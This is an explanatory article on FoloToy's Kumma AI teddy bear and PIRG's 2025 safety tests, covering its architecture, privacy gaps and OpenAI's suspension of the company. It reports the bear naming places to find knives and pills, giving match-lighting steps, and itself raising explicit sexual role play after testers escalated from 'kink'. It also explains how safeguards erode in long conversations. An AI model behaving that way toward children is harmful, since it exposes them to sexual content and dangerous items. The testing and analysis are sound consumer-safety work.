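# FoloToy's Kumma: the AI teddy bear that discussed sex and knives with testers

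## How the Kumma bear worked and who was behind it

Kumma is a $99 plush teddy bear from a small company called FoloToy that holds spoken conversations. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group usually known as PIRG, reported that the bear had told adult testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sex with them at length. FoloToy paused sales, and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model generated the bear's replies, suspended the company. FoloToy resumed sales within about two weeks of the report.

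Kumma is an AI toy, which means it holds open-ended spoken conversations by sending what it hears to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that writes a new reply to whatever it receives. The model runs in a data centre, not in the toy. FoloToy used another company's model, GPT-4o, through developer access, a paid connection that lets companies use the model in their own products.

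### The toymaker and the testers

*From AI-powered bunnies to ‘live’ figures, startup reinvents smart toys* (Pan, 2024) profiled FoloToy six months after Larry Wang and Guo Xinghua founded it in August 2023. The company was then in Shanghai and worked with more than a dozen toymakers, mostly adding conversation to existing toys. One of its most popular products was a toy rabbit that originally played recorded bedtime stories. Another was Frank Murphy, a collectable figure for adults that chatted in six languages and cost 5,500 yuan (roughly $770). "We are standing on the shoulders of giants," Wang told Pan, meaning that a startup could now use technology that only big companies could have built before.

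CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* and AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* both place FoloToy in Singapore by the time of the PIRG report, though the bears still shipped from China. The forum post *AI Teddy Bears* puts FoloToy at 2 to 10 employees, based on LinkedIn and the company's website.

PIRG's annual toy safety reports have mostly covered hazards such as lead paint, small parts and magnets. The fortieth edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), added a long chapter on AI toys. PIRG bought four of them, each for under $200: Kumma, a stuffed rocket from Curio called Grok (unrelated to the chatbot of that name), and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Robot MINI could not hold an internet connection, so the results cover only the other three. The researchers talked to the toys themselves, without involving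 children, and PIRG consulted developmental psychologists about its concerns and testing methods.

### From the paw to the speaker

To talk to Kumma, users have to hold down a button in its paw while they speak. A removable plastic box behind a zip inside the bear contains the battery, microphone and speaker. FoloToy says the box measures 55 by 50 by 40 millimetres and connects to ordinary home Wi-Fi. The company's panda, Momo, has the same model number, F-202, which suggests that the plush animals are interchangeable covers for one device.

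What happens to the recording next is on record for FoloToy's toys in general. FoloToy's *Using Your Own API*, a guide for developers who want to run their own server, describes one route for all of the company's products:

1. The toy streams the audio over the internet to a server.
2. The server passes the audio to a speech-to-text service, which returns a written transcript.
3. The server sends the transcript to a large language model, which writes a reply.
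4. A text-to-speech service turns the reply into audio, and the toy plays it.

PIRG's tests and FoloToy's sales page confirm Kumma's button, Wi-Fi connection, language model and spoken replies. The steps that convert speech to text and back are inferred from the general guide. The inference is safe because voice products usually work this way. The research lab Kyutai describes its voice system as the same three parts (speech-to-text, a language model and text-to-speech), and Curio describes a similar round trip over Wi-Fi for its toys. It is unknown which companies' speech services handled Kumma's audio. The guide lists five options for speech-to-text alone.

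According to HackerNoon's *DIY LLM Toys*, the server software that FoloToy gives to hobbyists defines a toy's character with two pieces of text, an opening line and a prompt. The prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words. The sample prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." Kumma's opening line introduced it as "your best AI friend", but nobody outside FoloToy seems to have published its prompt.

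The model then builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Each candidate token gets a score *z*, and its probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. FoloToy's guide gives a default temperature of 0.7 and a default limit of 200 tokens per reply, or around 150 English words. If one token would be three times as likely as its only alternative at a temperature of 1, it is about 4.8 times as likely at 0.7, and the software still picks the alternative roughly one time in six. A different pick can change everything that follows. Kumma as sold may have used other settings, but Murray and colleagues did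 see the effect of the randomness, since the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question.

An owner can swap the model because it is a separate part of the chain. The bear used GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model on FoloToy's website. PIRG also ran it on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. By January 2026, buyers could also load a chatbot they had made with a tool called Coze, according to the sales page. Two identical bears could therefore behave quite differently, and a parent can learn little about one model from a test of another. Most owners presumably kept GPT-4o. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* later stated that the company's toys do not rely on any single model provider by default.

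### Hello Barbie and the script that anyone could read

Toys that listen over the internet are older than today's chatbots. Mattel's Hello Barbie went on sale in November 2015 at $74.99, for children six and up, as Reese reported in *Wi-Fi-enabled ‘Hello Barbie’ records conversations with kids* (2015). The first half of its speech processing was nearly the same as Kumma's. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to the servers of ToyTalk, Mattel's partner in San Francisco, and speech recognition turned it into text.

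After that step, the two toys worked differently. ToyTalk's server chose each reply from 8,000 lines that writers had scripted and actors had recorded. Vlahos (2015) sat in with the writers and described their method in *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*. For a line such as "Hey, how are you?" they listed dozens of words a child might answer with. "Good" or "fine" led to "Great! Me, too", and "bad" led to "I'm sorry to hear that." A question about favourite music had nearly 200 prepared answers. If the child's reply matched nothing on the list, the doll played an all-purpose line like "Really? No way!" The writers also planned for awkward moments. A child who mentioned bullying would hear that this was something to talk to a grown-up about.

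Mattel could therefore read everything the doll would say before selling it. Anyone else could read it too, because the dialogue was available as a document of more than 260 pages. The software could still mishear a child and play a cheerful line at a terrible moment, but somebody had approved every line.

GPT-4o has no fixed list of replies. Even if a reply were only twenty words long, with ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10²⁰ possible replies, and the model's choice among them depends on everything said earlier in the conversation. A company can only shape the replies in bulk, through safeguards (PIRG calls them guardrails) such as instructions, training and filters meant to keep the replies suitable, and then test a sample. PIRG could also test only a sample, and Murray and colleagues describe the replies they printed as "simply a sample". A hundred harmless answers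 would not rule out a bad one on the next try. Nor does one bad answer show how often the bear would give it, and PIRG published no such rates.

A filter can also catch a bad reply after the model writes it and before the speaker plays it. FoloToy's design makes this harder. According to the developer guide, the toys accept only streamed replies, text that arrives piece by piece, and play the audio in sequence as it comes. A filter that waited for the whole reply would keep the child waiting too. Checking sentence by sentence would let the toy say the first sentence before the model had written the last. It is unclear which filters, if any, Kumma had at this stage when PIRG tested it.

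Hello Barbie could explain why the sky is blue only if a writer had anticipated the question, while Kumma can attempt an answer to nearly anything, which is its appeal. Mattel still withdrew the scripted doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy, problems that come with a microphone and an internet connection whether or not the answers are scripted.

### What PIRG found about the product

Kumma's $99 price did not include unlimited conversation. FoloToy was introducing a subscription, and a FoloToy product page offers one free month, then charges $4.90 a month.

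Kumma came with no stated age range. Many news reports mistakenly gave it one, probably because PIRG's own summary describes the AI toys as a group as marketed for ages 3 to 12, which is the range for Curio's Grok. FoloToy's sales page offers the bear to "both kids and adults", but the company's marketing strongly suggests it had children in mind. In 2024 its website, titled *My First AI Friend who Listens & Grows*, promised connections "that help children learn, share, and imagine", and by January 2026 its shop slogan was "Built for Curious Kids."

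The three working toys differed a good deal in what they offered parents:

| | Kumma | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it records | Only while someone holds the button | Whenever it is on | After a wake phrase, then until 10 seconds after speech ends |
| Age setting | None | Yes | Yes |
| Reports for parents | None | Full transcripts | Summaries, with inaccurate times |
| Published data policy | None that PIRG could find | Keeps transcripts for 90 days; names four outside companies | Keeps biometric data for up to three years; names no outside companies |

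Kumma does best on the first row of the table. Murray and colleagues call its hold-to-talk button the safest way for a toy to listen, whereas Curio's rocket several times interrupted conversations that were not addressed to it. The bear comes last on every other row. FoloToy advertised a "parent dashboard" for monitoring a child's experience, but the testers found no such feature on the website. They could enter some background about a child, but it made no visible difference to the conversation. Parents could not set a time limit either, though the rivals were no better on this, and Miko's paid limits did not apply to the robot itself.

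The missing data policy matters because the chain described above runs through several companies. Whoever supplies the chosen model presumably receives at least a transcript of what the child said. Parents had no way to learn which companies provided the speech services, how long anyone kept the recordings, or how to have them deleted. During setup, the owner also had to connect through the bear's own unsecured Wi-Fi hotspot, and Windows warned the testers that other people might see what they sent over it. PIRG describes this as a theoretical risk and did not try to exploit it.

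The Federal Trade Commission's current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), requires a company whose online service is directed to children to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A recording of a child's voice has counted as personal information since 2013, according to the commission. PIRG's testers could talk to Kumma straight out of the box and again after setting it up on the website, and they saw no request for a parent's consent either time.

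The regulation has a category for services that are directed to children but don't have them as the main audience. A company in that category may limit the protections to users who identify as under 13, but it must first find out who those users are, normally by asking their age. FoloToy might have argued that Kumma fit this category because the bear is for adults too, but Kumma had no age setting.

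A better defence is that, under a 2017 policy, the Federal Trade Commission will not take action over missing consent if a company uses a child's audio only as a substitute for typed words and deletes it straight afterwards. Kumma's audio may well have met those conditions, but the company must also explain in its privacy policy how it collects, uses and deletes the audio, and PIRG could find no such policy. The exemption also covers only the audio file, so it does not apply to personal information in the transcript, such as a full name and home address that a child tells the bear.

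PIRG wrote only that toys "may not collect correct consent", and none of this is a legal ruling against FoloToy. The commission does pursue toymakers under COPPA, though. In 2025 it brought a case against Apitor Technology, accusing it of collecting children's precise locations without their parents' permission. After the report, Cross told Mashable that FoloToy had begun asking for parental consent in Kumma's web settings.

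## What Kumma told the testers and why its safeguards failed

PIRG's testers worked through questions in four categories: inappropriate content and sensitive topics, features that encourage a child to keep playing, privacy, and parental controls. They asked Kumma, Grok and Miko 3 the questions about inappropriate topics both at the start of a conversation and during longer conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. For the published comparison, they set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3. Murray and colleagues do not report failure rates, the number of testers or the number of conversations, so readers cannot calculate how often the toys failed.

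### Knives on one model, matches on another

The testers asked about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. Kumma, running its default model, GPT-4o, told them where to find all of these except guns. For knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and said it was important to ask an adult for help. Miko 3 gave likely places for matches and plastic bags, and Curio's Grok only for plastic bags. A New York Times reporter's friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, though only by pushing harder.

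These are fairly mild failures. A child who has watched a parent cook already knows where the knives are, and the bear can only name the usual places because it has no information about the house. Answers about pills and matches are more worrying because parents often keep them out of sight.

Kumma gave its most alarming answer about household objects when the testers switched the bear to Mistral Large and asked how to light a match. It explained the technique in numbered steps, in a cheerful, child-friendly voice, before calling matches a job for grown-ups, warning against playing with them alone and offering to talk about fireflies instead.

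Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* wrongly credited the match instructions to OpenAI's chatbot. Futurism's *AI-Powered Toys Caught Telling 5-Year-Olds How to Find Knives* (2025) correctly attributed them to Mistral's model and all the other Kumma exchanges it described, including those about knives, to GPT-4o. Its headline is misleading, though, because no five-year-olds took part in the test. Five was only an age setting on the other two toys. PIRG did not report how GPT-4o answered the match-lighting question or how Mistral Large handled the topic of sex, so the results do not show which model was safer.

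### How the sexual conversations developed

When the testers raised sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge the question or send the user to an adult. Kumma was the most likely to answer. When asked what cocaine is, it called cocaine a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun, which is arguably better than silence. Miko 3 did worst when it misheard the user. It sometimes mistook "Hey Miko" for "CS GO", a shooting game for older players, and started chatting about the game.

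In longer conversations Kumma was more willing than the other toys to discuss crushes, and it gave tips on kissing. The testers then tried more adult subjects. One conversation began with the cartoon character Peppa Pig and innocent date ideas. The tester then mentioned having heard of "kink", a word for unconventional sexual practices. The bear replied with general remarks about trust and consent and asked what makes a relationship special. When the tester next asked what kinds of kink there were, the bear described five and asked which would be the most fun to explore.

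In other conversations, some lasting up to an hour, Kumma explained sex positions, gave instructions for tying up a partner, and described sexual role play between teachers and students and between parents and children. The bear brought up those role-play scenarios itself. In the most explicit conversation, the tester raised several sexual topics and kept asking about them, but Kumma also kept adding ideas the tester had not mentioned.

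Kumma's follow-up questions were part of the problem. PIRG had looked at such questions separately, as one of the ways toys hold a child's attention, and Kumma did rather well in that category. When a tester said goodbye, it answered "That's ok" and said it would be there later. Another toy, Grok, sometimes proposed doing something fun instead of stopping. Miko 3 once put on a scared face and shook its body, and when a tester wanted to play with friends, it started a music video. Kumma had no such tricks, but it often ended an answer with a question. That makes for good conversation about dinosaurs or bedtime stories, but when the subject was sex, its questions kept prompting the tester to continue.

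### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A language model normally keeps no memory between replies, so the toy's software resends the earlier exchanges with each new question. It also sends the toymaker's prompt, which makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. If a prompt is 200 words long and each exchange adds 100 words, the prompt makes up two thirds of the text at the first exchange and less than 4% after fifty.

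AI companies train their models to give such instructions extra weight, so the instructions have more influence than their share alone would suggest. But earlier replies also affect what the model says next. Models learn from their training text that conversations usually continue in the same way, so one frank answer about sex makes another more likely.

Less than three months before PIRG published its results, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company's statement about ChatGPT users in crisis, states that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade."

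Long conversations would produce more bad replies even if safeguards never weakened, because they contain more replies. If every reply had a 1% chance of being unsuitable, whatever came before it, a conversation with 60 replies would have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of including at least one bad reply. To show that safeguards weaken during a conversation, testers would need to find that a late reply is more likely to be unsafe than an early one.

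Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found just that. They tested three models that anyone can download, made by OpenAI, Meta and Google, with one request for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate program labelled every reply safe or unsafe. In the shorter conversations the researchers followed two alternative messages at every turn, which gave 2,048 possible conversations, and repeated this ten times. For the longer ones they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the program judged safe:

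| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Meta's Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Google's Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within the first six replies. It continued even as the simulated user's messages became milder, which led Salmani and Lewis to suspect that a model's earlier concessions, still present in the text, make it more likely to concede again. They are cautious about this because a user can still pursue a harmful request in mild language.

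This is good evidence that the weakening is real, but none of these models is the one in Kumma. The simulated user was also far more stubborn than most people, and was closest to PIRG's most persistent tester.

Tests with simulated children found much less serious problems. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) had one model play a child aged 7 to 11 who asked five questions in a row, and another model score the answers. They ran 100 scenarios on each of 13 models. Answer quality often fell from one question to the next, mainly in the weaker models, but mostly because of generic refusals and a loss of emotional support rather than a general rise in harmful content. Telling the model the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

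The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough. Still, after five or six replies, the stubborn user was getting unsafe answers about half the time, while the childlike user was mostly getting less helpful ones. Pressure from the user therefore seems to matter at least as much as the length of the conversation. Some kinds of drift also may not keep getting worse. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats a related problem, in which models lose track of earlier information, as fluctuation within limits.

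OpenAI has since worked on safety in long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Those figures come from internal tests of ChatGPT, and the work does not cover sexual content or toys.

### The toy that forgot and the toy that held its limits

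Miko 3 avoided the problem because it kept almost no memory of the conversation. One tester told it that his favourite colour was blue, immediately asked what his favourite colour was, and found that it could not answer. A special chat mode retained information for a few prompts, but otherwise every question was in effect the first, so earlier answers could not build up. The lack of memory did not prevent failures that need only a single question, like the one about matches, and it also makes the toy a dull companion.

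Grok kept to its limits even in long conversations. It talked readily about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a tester asked about having weapons as a Norse warrior, it steered the conversation back to make-believe. PIRG's results do not support Futurism's claim that the safeguards of all three toys slowly broke down in long conversations. Futurism gave the Norse battles and Miko 3's answer about matches as examples, but Grok also discussed Norse battles in short conversations, and Miko 3 could barely hold a long one.

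It is unclear how Curio achieved this, but one study suggests a possibility. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Grok and two other Curio toys. The toys kept returning to stock lines such as "What would you like to do today?", whatever the children had just said. These resets might stop a conversation from building towards something unsuitable, although nobody seems to have tested this. They also frustrated the children, and one girl who had asked repeatedly for a story concluded that the toy did not work.

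Kumma's safeguards may not have failed gradually. Murray and colleagues were surprised by how quickly the bear took up a sexual topic, and R.J. Cross, one of them, told Futurism that "kink" seemed to be a "trigger word" in follow-up tests. If that word would have prompted sexual talk in the first minute, the safeguards were inadequate from the start, and the length of the conversation mattered less than PIRG supposed. Testers could settle this by asking the same question in a fresh conversation. PIRG's method included such comparisons, but the only early answer from Kumma on a mature topic that it published is the one about cocaine. OpenAI's admission makes weakening safeguards a likely explanation for what happened in the hour-long conversations, but does not prove it.

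### Would a child ask?

Murray and colleagues at PIRG say a child would be unlikely to bring up "kink" or ask questions the way the testers did. But they point out that the bear picked up on an inappropriate word and then introduced explicit ideas of its own.

This answer is only partly convincing. A child could keep the conversation going without understanding the subject, because the bear asked follow-up questions that could be answered with "yes". In the sexual exchanges that PIRG published, though, the tester always asked another explicit question. PIRG did not describe a test in which someone gave vague answers or changed the subject, as a young child might, so we don't know whether Kumma would have continued without encouragement.

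PIRG's testers got the word "kink" from FoloToy. According to Cross, a colleague trying the demo on the company's website asked where to find matches. The demo responded about romantic matches instead, with a list of several dating apps that ended with "kink". So an innocent question could produce the word, at least in the demo. Children also pick up words from each other. In one scenario by Arif and colleagues, a child hears older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase, asks the chatbot what it means, and follows up with innocent questions that push towards an answer unsuitable for the child's age.

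Real children do test these toys. Dangol and colleagues watched children give Grok harder and harder sums and cheer when it failed. The children called the toys ugly and dumb, and one boy said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, which the toy misheard as a remark about rocks. The toys stayed friendly, and the researchers think this lack of reaction encouraged the children to go further. The study reports no sexual topics, but it was small, and adults were in the room. It supports the idea that children will test a toy's limits, but it doesn't show that they would raise the subjects PIRG's testers did.

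The objection is weak when applied to the answers about household objects. A young child could plausibly ask "Where can I find matches?" without a long conversation first. A test with adults could not examine what a child would do with the answer.

### Which part of the system failed

PIRG tested a finished product, so its results don't show how much OpenAI and FoloToy each contributed to the failure. GPT-4o's training may have been too weak for a children's toy. FoloToy's prompt may not have ruled out adult subjects, or the company may have had no filter to catch bad replies. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toymakers were required to use them or actually used them.

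Some evidence suggests that the fault lay with FoloToy. Curio's Grok behaved much better, and it probably also relied partly on OpenAI's technology, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data. However, it is not known which model Grok used. Kumma also gave unsuitable answers on models from two different companies, and the obvious thing those two versions had in common was FoloToy's own setup. Unlike some competitors, FoloToy did not even claim on its website to have robust safeguards.

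How much blame OpenAI deserves depends largely on whether the prompt told the model that it was talking to a child. GPT-4o is a general model for adults, and an answer about sex that suits an adult can be wrong for a seven-year-old. In single-question tests, Arif and colleagues found that stating the child's age raised the quality of answers by an average of 1.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5. When Kumma ran on Mistral Large, it called the tester "little buddy", which suggests that its prompt at least hinted at a young listener. If so, GPT-4o had probably received a similar hint and discussed sex anyway, which would put more of the blame on OpenAI.

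Putting the same questions to GPT-4o with and without FoloToy's prompt would help show how far the model and the prompt were each responsible, but no such comparison appears to have been published. The particular answers, at least, could be fixed. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks.

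## How FoloToy and OpenAI responded

PIRG published its report on Thursday 13 November 2025, and both companies acted almost at once. Landymore's Futurism article, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*, reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma. The company then told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products and was conducting a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". Larry Wang, its co-founder and chief executive, confirmed to CNN that it had withdrawn the whole range. On Friday 14 November, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, quoting an OpenAI email: "I can confirm we've suspended this developer for violating our policies."

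The pause in sales did not affect the bears people already owned, but OpenAI's suspension should have cut off their access to GPT-4o. Those bears could still have talked, since owners could choose Mistral's model and FoloToy could presumably change the default. It is unclear what owners heard from them during the suspension. Some news reports called the pause a recall, but FoloToy did not mention returns or refunds in its public statement.

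The pause lasted about ten days. On Monday 24 November, FoloToy announced on social media that it had begun "gradually restoring product sales" after "a full week of rigorous review" (Landymore, *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*). That Thursday, AFP found the bear on sale on the company's website at the old price of $99 (Malay Mail, *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale*, 2025).

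### What FoloToy said it had changed

FoloToy listed three measures in its statement: an internal safety audit, stronger content moderation and child-safety safeguards, and new safety rules "through our cloud-based system". If those rules are on a server, FoloToy can change them for bears already in people's homes, and can later loosen them without owners noticing.

People outside the company could check little of this. FoloToy did not name the model it was now using, publish any test results or identify an outside auditor. It also did not explain what had gone wrong, so parents could not tell whether it had rewritten its prompt, added a filter, changed the model or done all of these. The statement on its website does not mention OpenAI's suspension. In December 2025, two US senators asked FoloToy and five other companies what safeguards they had, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press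 Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

FoloToy pointed out that it was the only one of the three toymakers in PIRG's report to suspend sales. That is to its credit, but its bear had also done worst, and Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* suggested that the press coverage might explain why only FoloToy suspended sales.

R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that a week seemed "on the short side" but that the real question was whether the toys now behaved better. This seems right. A week is enough time to rewrite a prompt, which can be done in an afternoon, and to test the result on a large scale with simulated children, the method Arif and colleagues used. But it is very little time for an independent review, or for finding out how a new set-up behaves with real families.

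### Which model ran the bear afterwards

Before the pause, FoloToy advertised Kumma as running on GPT-4o. Engadget noticed that the new listing did not mention any model. Reporters who looked further reached different conclusions about which model Kumma used.

AFP found that FoloToy's website mentioned Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese technology company ByteDance. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore reported that the web portal where owners choose a model included GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking among its options. OpenAI had released both models that month.

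Both findings can be true. Coze is a platform, not a model, so its name doesn't identify the model that writes the replies, and the portal only offered a choice of models. Neither finding establishes which model the bear used by default, and Landymore could not determine this either. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* gives another answer, GPT-4o mini. This is probably a mix-up, because the article also covers a talking bunny from the Chinese toymaker Alilo, which advertises that model.

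The headline about restored access goes further than the evidence. Landymore's article says only that OpenAI was "seemingly" allowing FoloToy to use its models again, and neither company answered Futurism's questions. Landymore's later article, *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, reports that in March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

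FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Landymore also suggests that it may have used one of the OpenAI models that anyone can download, but GPT-5.1 is not one of those, so the label on the menu would still have been wrong. FoloToy could also have reached GPT-5.1 through another company that resells access. No published evidence favours any of these explanations, and OpenAI did not clarify the matter.

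FoloToy stopped advertising GPT-4o, and OpenAI says it had not lifted the suspension by March 2026. Kumma's default model after the pause is unknown, so Landymore's suggestion that FoloToy achieved most of its safety overhaul by swapping GPT-4o for GPT-5.1 is a guess.

### PIRG tests the bear again

PIRG tested Kumma again for *AI Comes to Playtime*, its December 2025 report on AI toys. The bear no longer explained how to light a match or talked about kinks. The report came out less than three weeks after the bear returned to sale, so FoloToy had evidently made a meaningful change.

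The result covers only two subjects, and a filter that simply blocked the words "kink" and "match" would pass a test on them. The original failures also came from two different models, so a clean result on one would not show that the other available models are safe. Because FoloToy did not explain its changes, nobody can tell which of them worked.

Coverage of the retest doesn't include the number of conversations, which also matters. If a bear still went wrong in one conversation out of fifty, testers who held 30 conversations would have about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing no failure. They would need roughly 150 conversations to bring that chance down to 5%.

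Better evidence came a year later, when PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report and Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even during longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The bear had done worst in long conversations in 2025, so this is a real improvement. The improvement had lasted, or FoloToy had renewed it, well after the publicity died down.

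After PIRG criticised Alilo's bunny in December 2025, the company told NBC News that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process", which sounds much like FoloToy's announcement. In the 2026 tests, the bunny still gave sexually explicit answers, including advice on safe words and padded cuffs. PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient." The second test was worth doing because parents could not have told from the two companies' 2025 promises which toy would improve.

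### How OpenAI controls what toymakers build

OpenAI limits ChatGPT to people aged 13 and over and has built a version for under-18s that treats sensitive topics differently. These limits apply to people who use OpenAI's service directly, but a child using an AI toy never opens an account. OpenAI's customer is the toymaker, which has developer access.

OpenAI relies on its usage policies to govern developers. The version in force when PIRG published its report, *Usage policies* (2025), had taken effect two weeks earlier, on 29 October. It warns that breaking the rules "may mean you lose access to our systems". When OpenAI explained FoloToy's suspension to reporters, it cited its ban on using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". OpenAI did not disclose the suspension's terms, such as its length or what FoloToy would have to do to end it.

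OpenAI's policies do not ban toys for young children. OpenAI has said that the companies making them are responsible for keeping minors safe and away from age-inappropriate content. It also expects them to follow COPPA where it applies and to get parents' consent. OpenAI offers developers moderation tools that can help filter out such content.

OpenAI also monitors the text that passes through its models using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as sexual or violent content. It says it does this "to help ensure our services are not used to harm minors". But OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published its conversations with Kumma. It is not publicly known whether the classifiers had flagged any of those conversations.

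OpenAI's classifiers may not have flagged the conversations because a classifier needs some sign that the user is a child, and OpenAI may have received only a transcript and never the voice. PIRG's testers were adults asking adult questions, so their transcripts would have looked ordinary. FoloToy's prompt could have supplied that sign, but only if it mentioned children.

OpenAI identified FoloToy as a customer and suspended it within a day of the report. But OpenAI may not always know which toys use its models. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI, when asked about the Alilo bunny, said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no activity from Alilo's web domain, and was investigating whether the toymaker was using its models some other way.

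Suspension is a strong penalty for a company of FoloToy's size, but it comes after the harm or, in this case, after someone else has tested the product. Landymore also wondered whether OpenAI would be as quick to cut off Mattel, with which it had announced a partnership in June 2025.

Cross argues that it makes little sense for AI companies that have not released child-safe versions of their chatbots to let outsiders build children's products on the same technology. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a toymaker can add a prompt, filters and a narrower range of subjects, and that the result may suit a child better than ChatGPT would. Curio's Grok may be an example. But this defence holds only if toymakers add these safeguards, and OpenAI has not shown that it checks whether they do.

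### PIRG signs up as a toymaker

At the start of March 2026, PIRG published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, for which its researchers applied for developer access from five AI companies. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that they applied under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which made the product's purpose fairly clear. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

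The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's. The speed is not surprising, since a basic chatbot character needs little more than a prompt. It is more notable that the researchers could build the bear on Anthropic's platform even though Anthropic had asked the right question.

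The companies' written rules differ more than their sign-up forms do:

| Company | Asked about children at sign-up | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for developers | PIRG built a simulated bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | 13 | Products for minors allowed if they do not exploit, endanger or sexualise them | Yes |
| Google | No | 13 | No products aimed at, or likely to attract, under-18s | Yes |
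| Anthropic | Yes | 18 | Products for minors need age-appropriate safeguards and must tell users they run on AI | Yes |
| xAI | No | 13 | Business terms lack the age limit in the consumer terms | No |
| Meta | No | 13 | – | No |

Google has the strictest rule for developers but did not ask them the question that would help it enforce that rule. PIRG found five toys on sale whose sellers claimed to use Google's models, apparently in breach of the company's terms, and more than 20 whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's. Some of these claims are doubtful, because a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products and others claimed to use both companies' systems at once. NBC News found that Anthropic's extra guidelines on products for minors never appeared to developers who signed up as individuals instead of organisations.

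The test measured how easily a developer can get access to AI companies' systems. Because the bear was a simulation that PIRG never sold, the test did not show what the companies would do once a toy was on the market and thousands of children's conversations were passing through their systems. A dishonest toymaker could also lie on any form. Still, Cross said that in an AI company's place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. The company could use the list to decide which customers to watch more closely, and a false answer would give it a simple reason to cut someone off. The test also makes it more plausible that a suspended company could come back under a new name, although PIRG did not show that FoloToy had done so.

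OpenAI answered the March report with nearly the same statement it had issued in December, about strict policies, enforcement and classifiers. Anthropic told NBC News that its own users must be adults because young people are more likely to be harmed by conversations with chatbots. It also said that developers must follow its rules on safeguards. Google and xAI did not reply to NBC News.

Three weeks later, on 24 March 2026, OpenAI released a set of safety policies, written as prompts, that developers can use to protect teenagers. They cover graphic sexual content, dangerous activities and romantic or violent role play, among other subjects, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). Kumma had failed in several of these areas. OpenAI described the policies as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and wrote them for teenagers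 rather than the younger children who usually own talking teddy bears. In May, OpenAI's terms of use still required its own users to be at least 13, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

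## The dispute over chatbots in toys and the rules that followed

In 2026, testers found that several other AI toys failed much as Kumma had, though some did not. By then the dispute had widened from Kumma to whether companies should sell chatbots to young children at all.

### Was Kumma an exception?

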